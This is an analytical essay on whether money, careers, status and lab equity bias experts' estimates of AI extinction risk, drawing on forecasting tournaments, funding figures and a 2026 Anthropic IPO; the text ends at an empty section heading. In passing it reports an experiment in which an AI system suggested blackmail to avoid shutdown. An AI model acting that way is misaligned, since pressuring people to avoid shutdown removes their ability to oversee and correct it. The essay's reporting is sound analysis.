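# Do career, funding and status incentives bias estimates of AI risk?

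## The disagreement over AI risk and how an incentive can distort an estimate

AI researchers, developers and forecasters sometimes estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, a number informally called p(doom). The exact event and date they have in mind vary, and their estimates vary far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Many of these people also stand to gain or lose from the answer they give. Some are paid to work on preventing the disaster, and others hold shares in the companies that would be to blame for it. Critics on each side claim that the other side's interests bias its estimates.

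The best-documented version of the disagreement comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or another source of danger, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics a year or two ahead. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the institute's research director in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, also by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2%. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster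 put the chance that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%. That event is far smaller than extinction, so the results don't show whether the 2022 gap has closed.

Argument did little to narrow the disagreement. Participants debated for months, partly in mixed teams and with cash prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported in 2023. The institute then ran an eight-week project with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration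 on AI risk*. A wide gap was expected, since the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed. How little they moved does need explaining, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The institute's researchers acknowledged that something other than evidence and argument might have influenced the estimates, and pointed to the psychological literature on motivated thinking, but they did not test the idea.

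### Knowledge, selection or incentive

One explanation is that the experts know something the superforecasters do not. Some of the tournament's questions have now resolved, and the experts did better on AI, though both groups' estimates were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that, across four tests of AI ability, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI systems achieved, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

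But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and participants' accuracy did not correlate with how much long-run risk they saw. This weakens the explanation that differences in knowledge cause the disagreement, but doesn't rule it out. The accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about climate technology and bioweapons, so it might not show a link between risk estimates and knowledge of AI alone.

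Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives the knowledge explanation some further support. The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. (One such concept is instrumental convergence, the thesis that advanced systems with quite different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.) Reading the arguments may make people worry or, just as plausibly, people who already worry may go and read the arguments. We can't tell which from this survey, because it was taken at one moment and nine in ten of those invited did not answer.

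This second possibility is a selection effect, in which groups differ because people with certain beliefs join or leave, not because membership changes anyone's beliefs. Selection could easily have affected the tournament. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Karger described pressures in the other direction too when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, and nobody knows the net effect. The most alarmed experts may have thought their time better spent on reducing the danger than on fifty hours of forecasting it. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong, which would have left a superforecaster group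 more worried than superforecasters in general.

One possible explanation is that experts have an incentive to give high estimates, because their subject, and with it their funding and importance, counts for more if the danger is real. The other topics in the tournament offer a rough check. Specialists in nuclear risk put extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at about 0.5%, and superforecasters put it at 0.07%. That sevenfold gap is close to the eightfold gap on AI, so a gap of this size can arise without anything peculiar to the AI business, such as its recent wealth. An incentive shared by all specialists in danger would still fit. On extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, the two groups agreed almost exactly, at about 0.004%. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not inflate every risk alike. However, a long record of asteroid impacts constrains those estimates, and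 there is no record of AI takeovers, so bias could distort the AI estimates much more. The same pattern could appear if experts simply knew more, since their knowledge would also make a difference mainly where there is no record to consult.

An incentive confound is a reward, correlated with expertise, for giving a high or low estimate. An observer can mistake its effect for the effect of knowledge. Most of the people who have thought longest about AI catastrophe are paid to think about it.

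### What goes into a stated estimate

It helps to take a single stated number apart. Four things can contribute to it, and the examples here are invented.

The first is evidence. A researcher watches a model deceive its testers and raises her estimate from 5% to 8%.

Selection can also raise a group's average estimate of AI risk. When a physicist who already expects disaster leaves physics for a safety institute, the institute's average rises even though nobody there has changed their mind.

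Motivated reasoning means coming to sincerely believe something because it benefits you or feels good to believe it. For example, an engineer with shares in a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) might look for flaws in every alarming paper but accept reassuring ones without scrutiny, and after two years sincerely think the risk is 1%.

In strategic reporting, a person states an estimate that differs from their private one. For example, a researcher who thinks the risk is 30% might tell a journalist it is 5% because her employer would dislike the higher number.

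All four can affect the same person's estimate, some raising it and others lowering it. Someone may have joined a company because she was worried about AI, grown less worried as her shares gained value, and then given the press a slightly lower number than she believed. A listener who hears only "5%" can't tell how much each of these influences changed it.

Strategic reporting, motivated reasoning and selection should be kept separate because they have different remedies. In an anonymous survey, the researcher in the last example can write 30%, provided she trusts the promise of anonymity. The engineer with the shares will still write 1%, because he believes it. So when a group gives the same figures in private as in public, that is good evidence against strategic reporting but almost none against motivated reasoning. Anonymity doesn't remove selection either. Detecting selection requires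 knowing what people believed before they joined, and even if it is found, the group's estimate may deserve respect. The physicist's move is evidence about the risk if he had found a sound argument, but not if he moved because gloomy subjects suit his temperament.

The prospect of being proved wrong might restrain motivated reasoning, but people estimating risk for 2100 face little of that prospect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament results, use this point to explain why nobody changed their mind. They think that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when any embarrassment was further in the future. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but unremarkable short-range ones.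 They also found that the same people overestimated how much long-range risk others would see in AI.

The pattern fits motivated reasoning but doesn't prove it. People also look for confirmation of beliefs that bring them no reward. In the interview, Karger gave an explanation that doesn't involve bias. An exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its start, so two people can agree about the next two years and disagree entirely about the next seventy.

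### Money, career and standing

There are also several kinds of incentive, and they work differently. The most obvious is money, which includes salaries, research grants, and equity (shares or share options in an employer, which staff usually earn over several years). Outsiders can at least estimate the size of financial incentives, and some of them end on a known date.

Career prospects can influence people before they are employed, which makes the effect harder to detect. A doctoral student who wants a job at a safety institute, or at a company whose managers dislike talk of extinction, has a reason to adopt the opinion that employer favours, or at least to express it. Comparisons of staff leave out the people who wanted these jobs but never got them.

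Status and identity, including a person's standing among colleagues and friends and sense of what their working life has been for, are the hardest incentives to measure. A reader commenting on the results of the eight-week debate argued that the two sides had unequal stakes. If the safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from one in a thousand to 2% or 3%. The asymmetry seems real, though the commenter may have overstated it, because superforecasters also have a reputation to protect for not being carried away by dramatic stories. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, for both groups among its 22 participants, one of the most informative things they could learn about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect group pressure or well-founded trust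 in their peers' judgment.

Money and career incentives can produce either kind of distortion, since people can lie for a salary or convince themselves that they deserve it. Identity distorts estimates mostly through motivated reasoning, because people are mainly trying to convince themselves. Its influence can also outlast a job, because a researcher who resigns loses the salary immediately but may keep the same friends and convictions for decades.

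### How far an incentive should discount testimony

Suppose now that a listener knows a speaker has an incentive. The common reaction is to ignore the speaker, or even to believe the opposite. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Let p be the listener's belief that the risk is serious before anyone speaks, *a* the probability that the speaker would warn if the risk is serious, and *b* the probability that the speaker would warn if it is not. After a warning the belief should be

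p × *a* / (p × *a* + (1 − p) × *b*).

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious. A neutral expert would warn with probability 0.9 if it is serious and 0.2 if it is not. The probability that the risk is serious and the expert warns is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that it is not serious and the expert still warns is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A warning therefore raises the listener's belief to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. The table adds a speaker who is paid to warn and one who is penalized for warning. The last column shows the listener's belief if the speaker gives no warning, calculated by the same rule.

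| Speaker | Warns if risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Paid to warn | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 5.5% |

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 4.5 for the neutral expert and 1.5 for the one who is paid to warn. The paid expert's warning is weak evidence because it would probably have come anyway. A listener who has gone up to 33% and then learns about the payment should come back down to 14%, which is still above the 10% where he began. The belief should end below 10% only if the speaker is more likely to warn when the risk is slight than when it is serious, and payment alone does not have that effect. If the speaker would warn whatever the facts are, the ratio is 1 and the belief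 stays at 10%.

The third speaker makes what lawyers call a statement against interest, a claim that loses the speaker money, standing or work if others believe it or act on it. The ratio is 10, and one such warning raises the belief above 50%. The last column shows the belief after no warning is given. It falls to 1.4% when a neutral expert is silent, but only to 5.5% when the silent person stood to lose by speaking, because that person had a good reason to keep quiet whether or not the belief was true.

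Additional paid warners strengthen the evidence only to the extent that they judge independently. Four who do so would raise the belief to 36%, slightly more than one neutral expert would. Four who share a funder, friends and a reading list may all warn in exactly the same circumstances, in which case their warnings count as one and the belief stays at 14%.

The discount applies only when we take someone's word. If a paid researcher publishes an experiment that others can repeat, or an argument whose steps they can check, they can judge the work without considering her salary, although it may still have influenced which experiments she ran. The discount is also limited because nobody knows the true values of *a* and *b*. A listener who thinks the danger absurd will naturally assume that people warn of it for bad reasons, set *b* high, and treat the result as confirming his opinion.

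A case from September 2026 shows how much depends on those values. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under human control, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that the company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate marketing by fear, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Readers who saw marketing put Hubinger in the table's second row, while those who saw an employee damaging his own company at the worst moment put him in the third. Two readers who both began at 10% could therefore finish at 14% and 53% after reading the same post, even if they disagreed only about who rewards whom for saying such things.

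## The case that safety researchers are rewarded for high estimates

In 2023, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about why the tournament's AI experts had given much higher risk estimates than its superforecasters. In the thread *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one reader blamed a "giant financial and status incentive" for safety workers to exaggerate the danger. He added that people who overestimate the danger are more likely to become safety researchers. Another reader was baffled, since anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. Someone replied that safety researchers' job security and position in society depend entirely on the risk being high.

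The critic's remark about who becomes a safety researcher describes selection, which can happen without any reward for high estimates. The baffled reader pointed out that selection would affect the forecasters too, because a forecaster who came to put the risk above 1% might leave forecasting to work on AI safety. Selection in both groups would widen the gap between their estimates without showing which group is closer to the truth. Another commenter doubted that the accusation applied to the tournament, because they thought the organisers had recruited experts on AI in general, many of whom had hardly thought about extinction. The commenter later became less sure of this, but if they were right, safety salaries can't explain much of the experts' 3% estimate.

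The accusation has since moved into politics. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The sums involved have also grown a great deal since the forum readers' argument.

### Who pays for safety research

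Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. The organisation committed slightly more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025.

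Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other main funders, though many of its figures are best guesses. Manifund is a website where donors pick projects to fund from public proposals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
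| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32m | about $138m |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because it includes a second fund that covers catastrophic risks more generally. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough, since some funders give to one another and Manifund may count that money twice.

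Funding is becoming less concentrated, but the list of funders makes the field look more varied than it is. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026, and the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The research group FAR.AI named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in its announcement of its 2025 fundraising, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). All three are on Manifund's list. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest newcomer, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it may have a quite different interest in whether estimates of AI risk are high or low.

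Few people make the decisions, too. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for the organisation's AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Some recruits come straight from university. A senior grantmaker named four of them in the comments, and a reader remarked that all had been to Harvard or Oxford. A researcher's next three years of salary can therefore depend on the impression she makes on two people with similar backgrounds.

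She can also find out what the grantmakers think. In the announcement of the expansion, Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking writes that people who took short timelines seriously (forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive soon) look increasingly correct. His opinion is about timing, not p(doom), and he adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI were far off. Still, an applicant who thinks worries about AI risk are overblown would probably not expect her application to be welcomed.

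However, the funders currently have more money than they can place. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers say they lack the staff to spend their budget and that the field has more promising projects than people to run them. An employer who can't fill its vacancies has less power over what its staff think. But the grantmaker who answered comments on the recruitment post also said that money from anyone else is scarcer and that some grantees are trying to diversify their funders. An established group that lost its largest funder would struggle to replace it. In an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that organisations like Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

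### What two insiders said about pressure

The closest thing to testimony from inside the field is a 2021 critique by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on existential risk. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's original and most influential school of thought. They argued that it mixes moral values into what looks like scientific analysis, and that it can lead to conclusions which, from another point of view, make catastrophe more likely.

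In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), the post announcing the paper, Cremer described how colleagues had received it. The published text was the twenty-eighth version, and more than twenty people had reviewed the paper. She and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to disagree. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders who held the views the paper criticised. They privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticising central figures might lose the pair funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about the paper, and that many people had privately thanked them for saying what they would not dare to write themselves. In *How effective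 altruists ignored risk* (2023), she called existential risk a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists).

Several funders replied under the post. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry for what the authors had been through and offered to pay for further criticism. A grantmaker wrote that he would not hold such a paper against anyone when making funding decisions. Someone from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted the funders would be displeased had not spoken for them, and the head of EA Funds said that he too wanted to fund critiques. Cremer had acknowledged that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified.

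Researchers may still censor themselves because they expect punishment, even if the funder would never have punished anybody. This self-censorship is hard to detect because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write.

One commenter thought the paper was weak because it made assertions where it needed arguments, and believed this was the main cause of the resistance. They also said that funders should eventually stop funding people who consistently argue badly. Another asked, in effect, how a funder can tell bad arguments from unwelcome ones. A grantmaker who judges quality by reading the work and forming an impression can end up rewarding agreement without intending to. This difficulty applies to any field with one dominant funder.

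However, none of this shows pressure to give high estimates. Cremer and Kemp complained that their field dismissed bans on dangerous technologies too quickly, and one reader took them to mean that stopping the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) was a real option. They did not argue that extinction is unlikely, and somebody who thinks the risk is 90% and wants to halt AI research might make the same complaint. Their experience is evidence that researchers were afraid to depart from their funders' outlook, which they could do by giving either higher or lower estimates.

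At least one funder has also offered to pay for arguments that changed its own estimates about AI. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million. The fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AI and suffer an existential catastrophe if someone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070. An entrant could win the full sum by moving this figure below 3% or above 75%. FTX collapsed that November, before the deadline for entries.

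Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 between six essays. Most of the winners gave reasons to think the danger was smaller or further away. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who shared a first prize of $50,000, argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities. David Wheaton won a second prize for an essay that put the chance of an AI system hiding its goals during training at under 1% by default. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

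This is evidence against the view that the funder pays for alarming conclusions. It is weaker evidence against the subtler worry about careers, because a $50,000 prize supports a writer for some months, while an institute can support a researcher for decades. Steady funding for people whose findings might lower risk estimates would be better evidence. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, comes fairly close, since such data would be useful whether it raised or lowered those estimates.

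### The pay researchers give up

The most common reply to the charge of greed is that the same people could earn far more by building AI. On the non-profit side, for example, Manifund lists two engineering jobs at the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, at $250,000 to $350,000, and a product manager's job there at $100,000 to $150,000. Schmidt Sciences offers $160,000 for a fellowship that includes work on trustworthy AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock awards alone at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. These jobs are not strictly comparable, but Coefficient Giving evidently sees a pay gap, because it encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent.

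So money doesn't explain well why a gifted engineer would join a safety non-profit. It might explain more about someone with no offer from an AI company, whose best option could be a career-change grant of up to $200,000 from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The comparison doesn't apply to safety researchers inside the companies, who earn company pay.

The pay gap can even strengthen motivated reasoning after someone chooses safety work. A person who has turned down a million dollars a year to prevent a catastrophe has a strong motive to keep believing that the catastrophe is likely. The motive would be a need to justify the sacrifice rather than greed, and a larger sacrifice would make the belief harder to give up.

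Another reply is that many people held the view before there was any money in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, long before large donors took an interest, and Berger told Smith that his organisation's attention to AI looked "really weird" to outsiders ten years ago. Grants can't have caused these people's original beliefs, but they may have helped sustain them. The reply also doesn't apply to newcomers. Coefficient Giving's spending has risen sixfold since 2024, so a growing share of the field must have arrived when the money was already there.

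### How high an estimate the work needs

An organisation that exists to reduce a risk loses its purpose if the risk turns out to be negligible. For example, the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks founded, published the 2023 statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. If its staff became convinced that the danger was one in a million, they would have to find the organisation another purpose or close it. Their skills are in demand, so they could find other jobs, but they would lose colleagues, a reputation and the reason for several years of work.

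Defenders answer that even a small risk is enough to justify funders' interest. Berger said his organisation originally became interested in AI because the outcome was large enough to justify attention even though its probability was low. If funders think this way, researchers don't need to claim a 90% risk to get funding, because 10% would be enough.

To take invented numbers, suppose a research programme costs $10 million and removes a thousandth of the extinction risk, whatever that risk is, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. At a risk of 10%, the programme saves 0.1 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. At 1% it saves 80,000, at $125 each. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the cost is about $330 per life. If the best alternative use of the money saves a life for $5,000, the programme is worth funding at any risk above 0.025%, or one in 4,000,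 so a researcher who agreed entirely with the superforecasters could still justify her work.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the programme removes a thousandth of the risk. If it removes only a millionth, the break-even point rises to 25%, and someone who wants funding for it does have a motive to believe the risk is high. She has an equally good motive to overrate her own research, which would be easier and attract less attention. Causes also compete for funding. Coefficient Giving pays for work on pandemics, global health and farm animals as well as AI, and in this calculation the value of the AI work is proportional to the risk, so it keeps rising past the break-even point.

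Very high estimates can also lose a researcher support. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain will tend to favour stopping AI development, and may well see little value in the research programmes that others want to fund. Manifund reports that the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds do not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working quietly for years, and little of it from splashy public communication. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a critic of its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he saw a real risk of many people in the movement being too cozy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that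 would hurt the companies much. These people have different aims, but all three accounts suggest that moderation may be rewarded.

### Attention, praise and consistency

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, makes an accusation that depends much less on grants. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, he asks why some people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. Part of his answer is that some companies want investors or regulation. He also says that raising alarm is an easy way for individuals to get attention and lets them present themselves as saviours, and that it can help businesses that sell compliance with new safety laws.

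Ng also says he has seen people start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention, praise or other rewards, and become more alarmist. In his account, after a few such steps, commitment and consistency bias keeps them going in the same direction, because people feel obliged to agree with what they said before. This could happen without any dishonesty if someone chose the more dramatic of two phrases and gradually came to believe it.

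Ng names nobody who went through this. He admits that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies rather than motives. The pressure to be consistent would apply equally to sceptics, who also have audiences. It applies to Ng himself, who mentions that he wrote against exaggerated fears of AI in the previous year's Halloween issue.

Better evidence supports the first half of his account, that audiences reward alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an event in Berkeley for people who make videos about AI. One speaker, Drew Spartz, had published a video about an experiment in which an AI system suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. Another speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, used to work on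 security at Anthropic and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. He had struggled to interest strangers in his subject until he began telling them, "I think we might all die."

Spartz is not a researcher, and someone can change a title without changing their beliefs. Ladish's case is closer to what Ng has in mind, because Ladish runs a research group and found by trial and error that the starkest wording worked best. Nothing suggests that his estimate rose as a result. He may have held the same view all along and only then found the courage or the occasion to say it.

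Safety groups now pay for this kind of publicity. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another safety non-profit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The fellowship that organised the Berkeley event required its members to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, a subject broad enough to include job losses as well as extinction.

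The other side also pays influencers. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* reports that a group called Build American AI first hired lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry and then turned to warnings about China, with marketing agencies offering sums such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. People who worry about hidden persuasion can fairly criticise both campaigns, but paying presenters for publicity doesn't show that any researcher changed an estimate. It doesn't necessarily change the presenter's mind either. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the newspaper afterwards that he leans towards thinking it silly to suppose AI would kill us.

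### Which reward could matter most

One reader in the forum thread thought that incentives alone made a poor explanation, because the same kind of argument can easily be adapted to different groups. AI developers could be playing down the danger to protect their profits and standing, and specialists in nuclear war or climate change could be exaggerating the risks they study. The same reader accepted that motivated reasoning might explain some of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but wanted evidence. It helps to ask what pattern each reward would produce if it affected the estimates.

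Grants and jobs would mainly discourage very low estimates. Someone who came to think the risk was one in a million would lose the reason for her work and probably stop publishing on the subject. Above a few per cent, the financial reward for a higher estimate is much weaker, and fear of disagreeing with a dominant funder should pull people towards the middle. But the estimates of worried people do not cluster there. Hubinger's was over 10%, the worried group in the eight-week debate had a median between 20% and 25%, and Yampolskiy's is 99%. Some of the variation arises because these estimates refer to different events and dates, but funding is an unlikely cause of the rest.

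Attention could push a few public figures towards more extreme estimates, but it much more clearly affects which estimates the public hears, because a researcher who puts the risk at 4% is a less interesting guest. People who learn about the field from videos and interviews will therefore overestimate how alarmed it is, even if every speaker is sincere.

The career incentive seems the strongest of these, because income, friendships and a sense of purpose all depend on the same belief, and because it affects even people who have never thought about money. It could partly explain why safety researchers' estimates are as high as they are, by making it hard for anyone in the field to settle on a figure well below 1%. But selection would remove low estimates just as thoroughly, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom apply for jobs in the field. Neither the incentive nor selection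 gives a researcher who already puts the risk at 10% much reason to say 50%.

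## The case that AI company staff and capabilities researchers are rewarded for low estimates

AI companies usually pay their technical staff partly in equity. Employees may get stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed at the time of the grant, or restricted stock units, which become shares once they meet conditions such as staying for a set time. Employees earn both gradually, and the value of both depends on what investors will eventually pay for the company.

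Investors in a frontier lab pay mainly for growth, which comes from training better models and selling their use. Anthropic acknowledged this in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before going public. According to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company plans to use its AI systems to build their successors and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If such a company stopped training for a year while its rivals continued, it would probably lose customers and be worth less, leaving all its shareholders poorer, including the employees who had recommended stopping.

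Recently granted options are the most sensitive to changes in the share price. Suppose a share costs $100. An employee who can buy at $80 has a gain of $20 and would lose all of it if the price fell to $80. An early colleague who can buy at $1 would keep $79 of her $99 gain.

Fear of dying in an AI catastrophe should do little to offset these incentives, because one person's honesty changes the overall risk very little. Shareholders also lose no more money in an extinction than in a bankruptcy, since shares can't fall below zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer who raises the alarm loses $3 million and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If she values her own life at $10 million, the added safety is worth $10 to her, so she would keep quiet if she were selfish. If she were altruistic, she would have a strong reason to speak, because the same act saves 8,000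 lives in expectation out of 8 billion.

### The sums at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on its existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including the options and stock units it has promised. The shares ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed yet, but it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

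Anthropic's share price has risen so fast that many employees now have a far larger conflict of interest than when they took the job. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) traces the price from $5.61 in March 2025 to $25.91 in February 2026 and about $71 in September. A promise of 100,000 shares was worth $561,000 at the March 2025 price and $8.3 million at the offer price.

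The prospectus gives only totals, so nobody outside the company knows what a typical employee holds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) multiplies the 2.8 billion shares covered by options and stock units by $83 and divides by 5,300 employees to get nearly $44 million each. This calculation leaves out the roughly $5 billion staff would have to pay to exercise their options, and former employees probably hold some of the awards.

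The average is also much higher than the median employee's stake, because early recruits own so much. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Since 2,800 is slightly over half the workforce, the median would be somewhat above $10 million. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* notes that Hill's figures come from a model and that Reuters could not verify them.

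Staff can't sell all their shares immediately. Eligible employees can sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first trading day and another 35% after the company publishes its annual results for 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These plans reduce the risk of insider trading, but they also mean that someone who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model will probably still own most of her shares when she reports it. If she has $9 million left in shares and the news cuts the price by 30%, she loses $2.7 million, so she may prefer to report the flaw after her next sale.

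Investors may not punish every kind of caution. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment (work on making models do what people intend). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) mentions the delay and reports that the shares opened at $96.62 on a Monday after closing at $91.88. But other AI shares were recovering too, and investors expected index funds to buy Anthropic's, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. They might react very differently to a halt with no end date.

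People who leave an AI company usually forfeit any equity that has not vested. This weakens a defence often made of company staff, that AI researchers can change jobs easily and so don't have to believe anything for the sake of a salary. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. OpenAI has reduced what people lose by leaving early. It told staff in 2025 that it would drop the six-month wait before any equity vested, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* reports.

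People who resign may also keep the shares they have already earned, so they no longer answer to a manager but still have a financial interest in the company. However, someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can risk angering her employer, which few people on an ordinary salary can do.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

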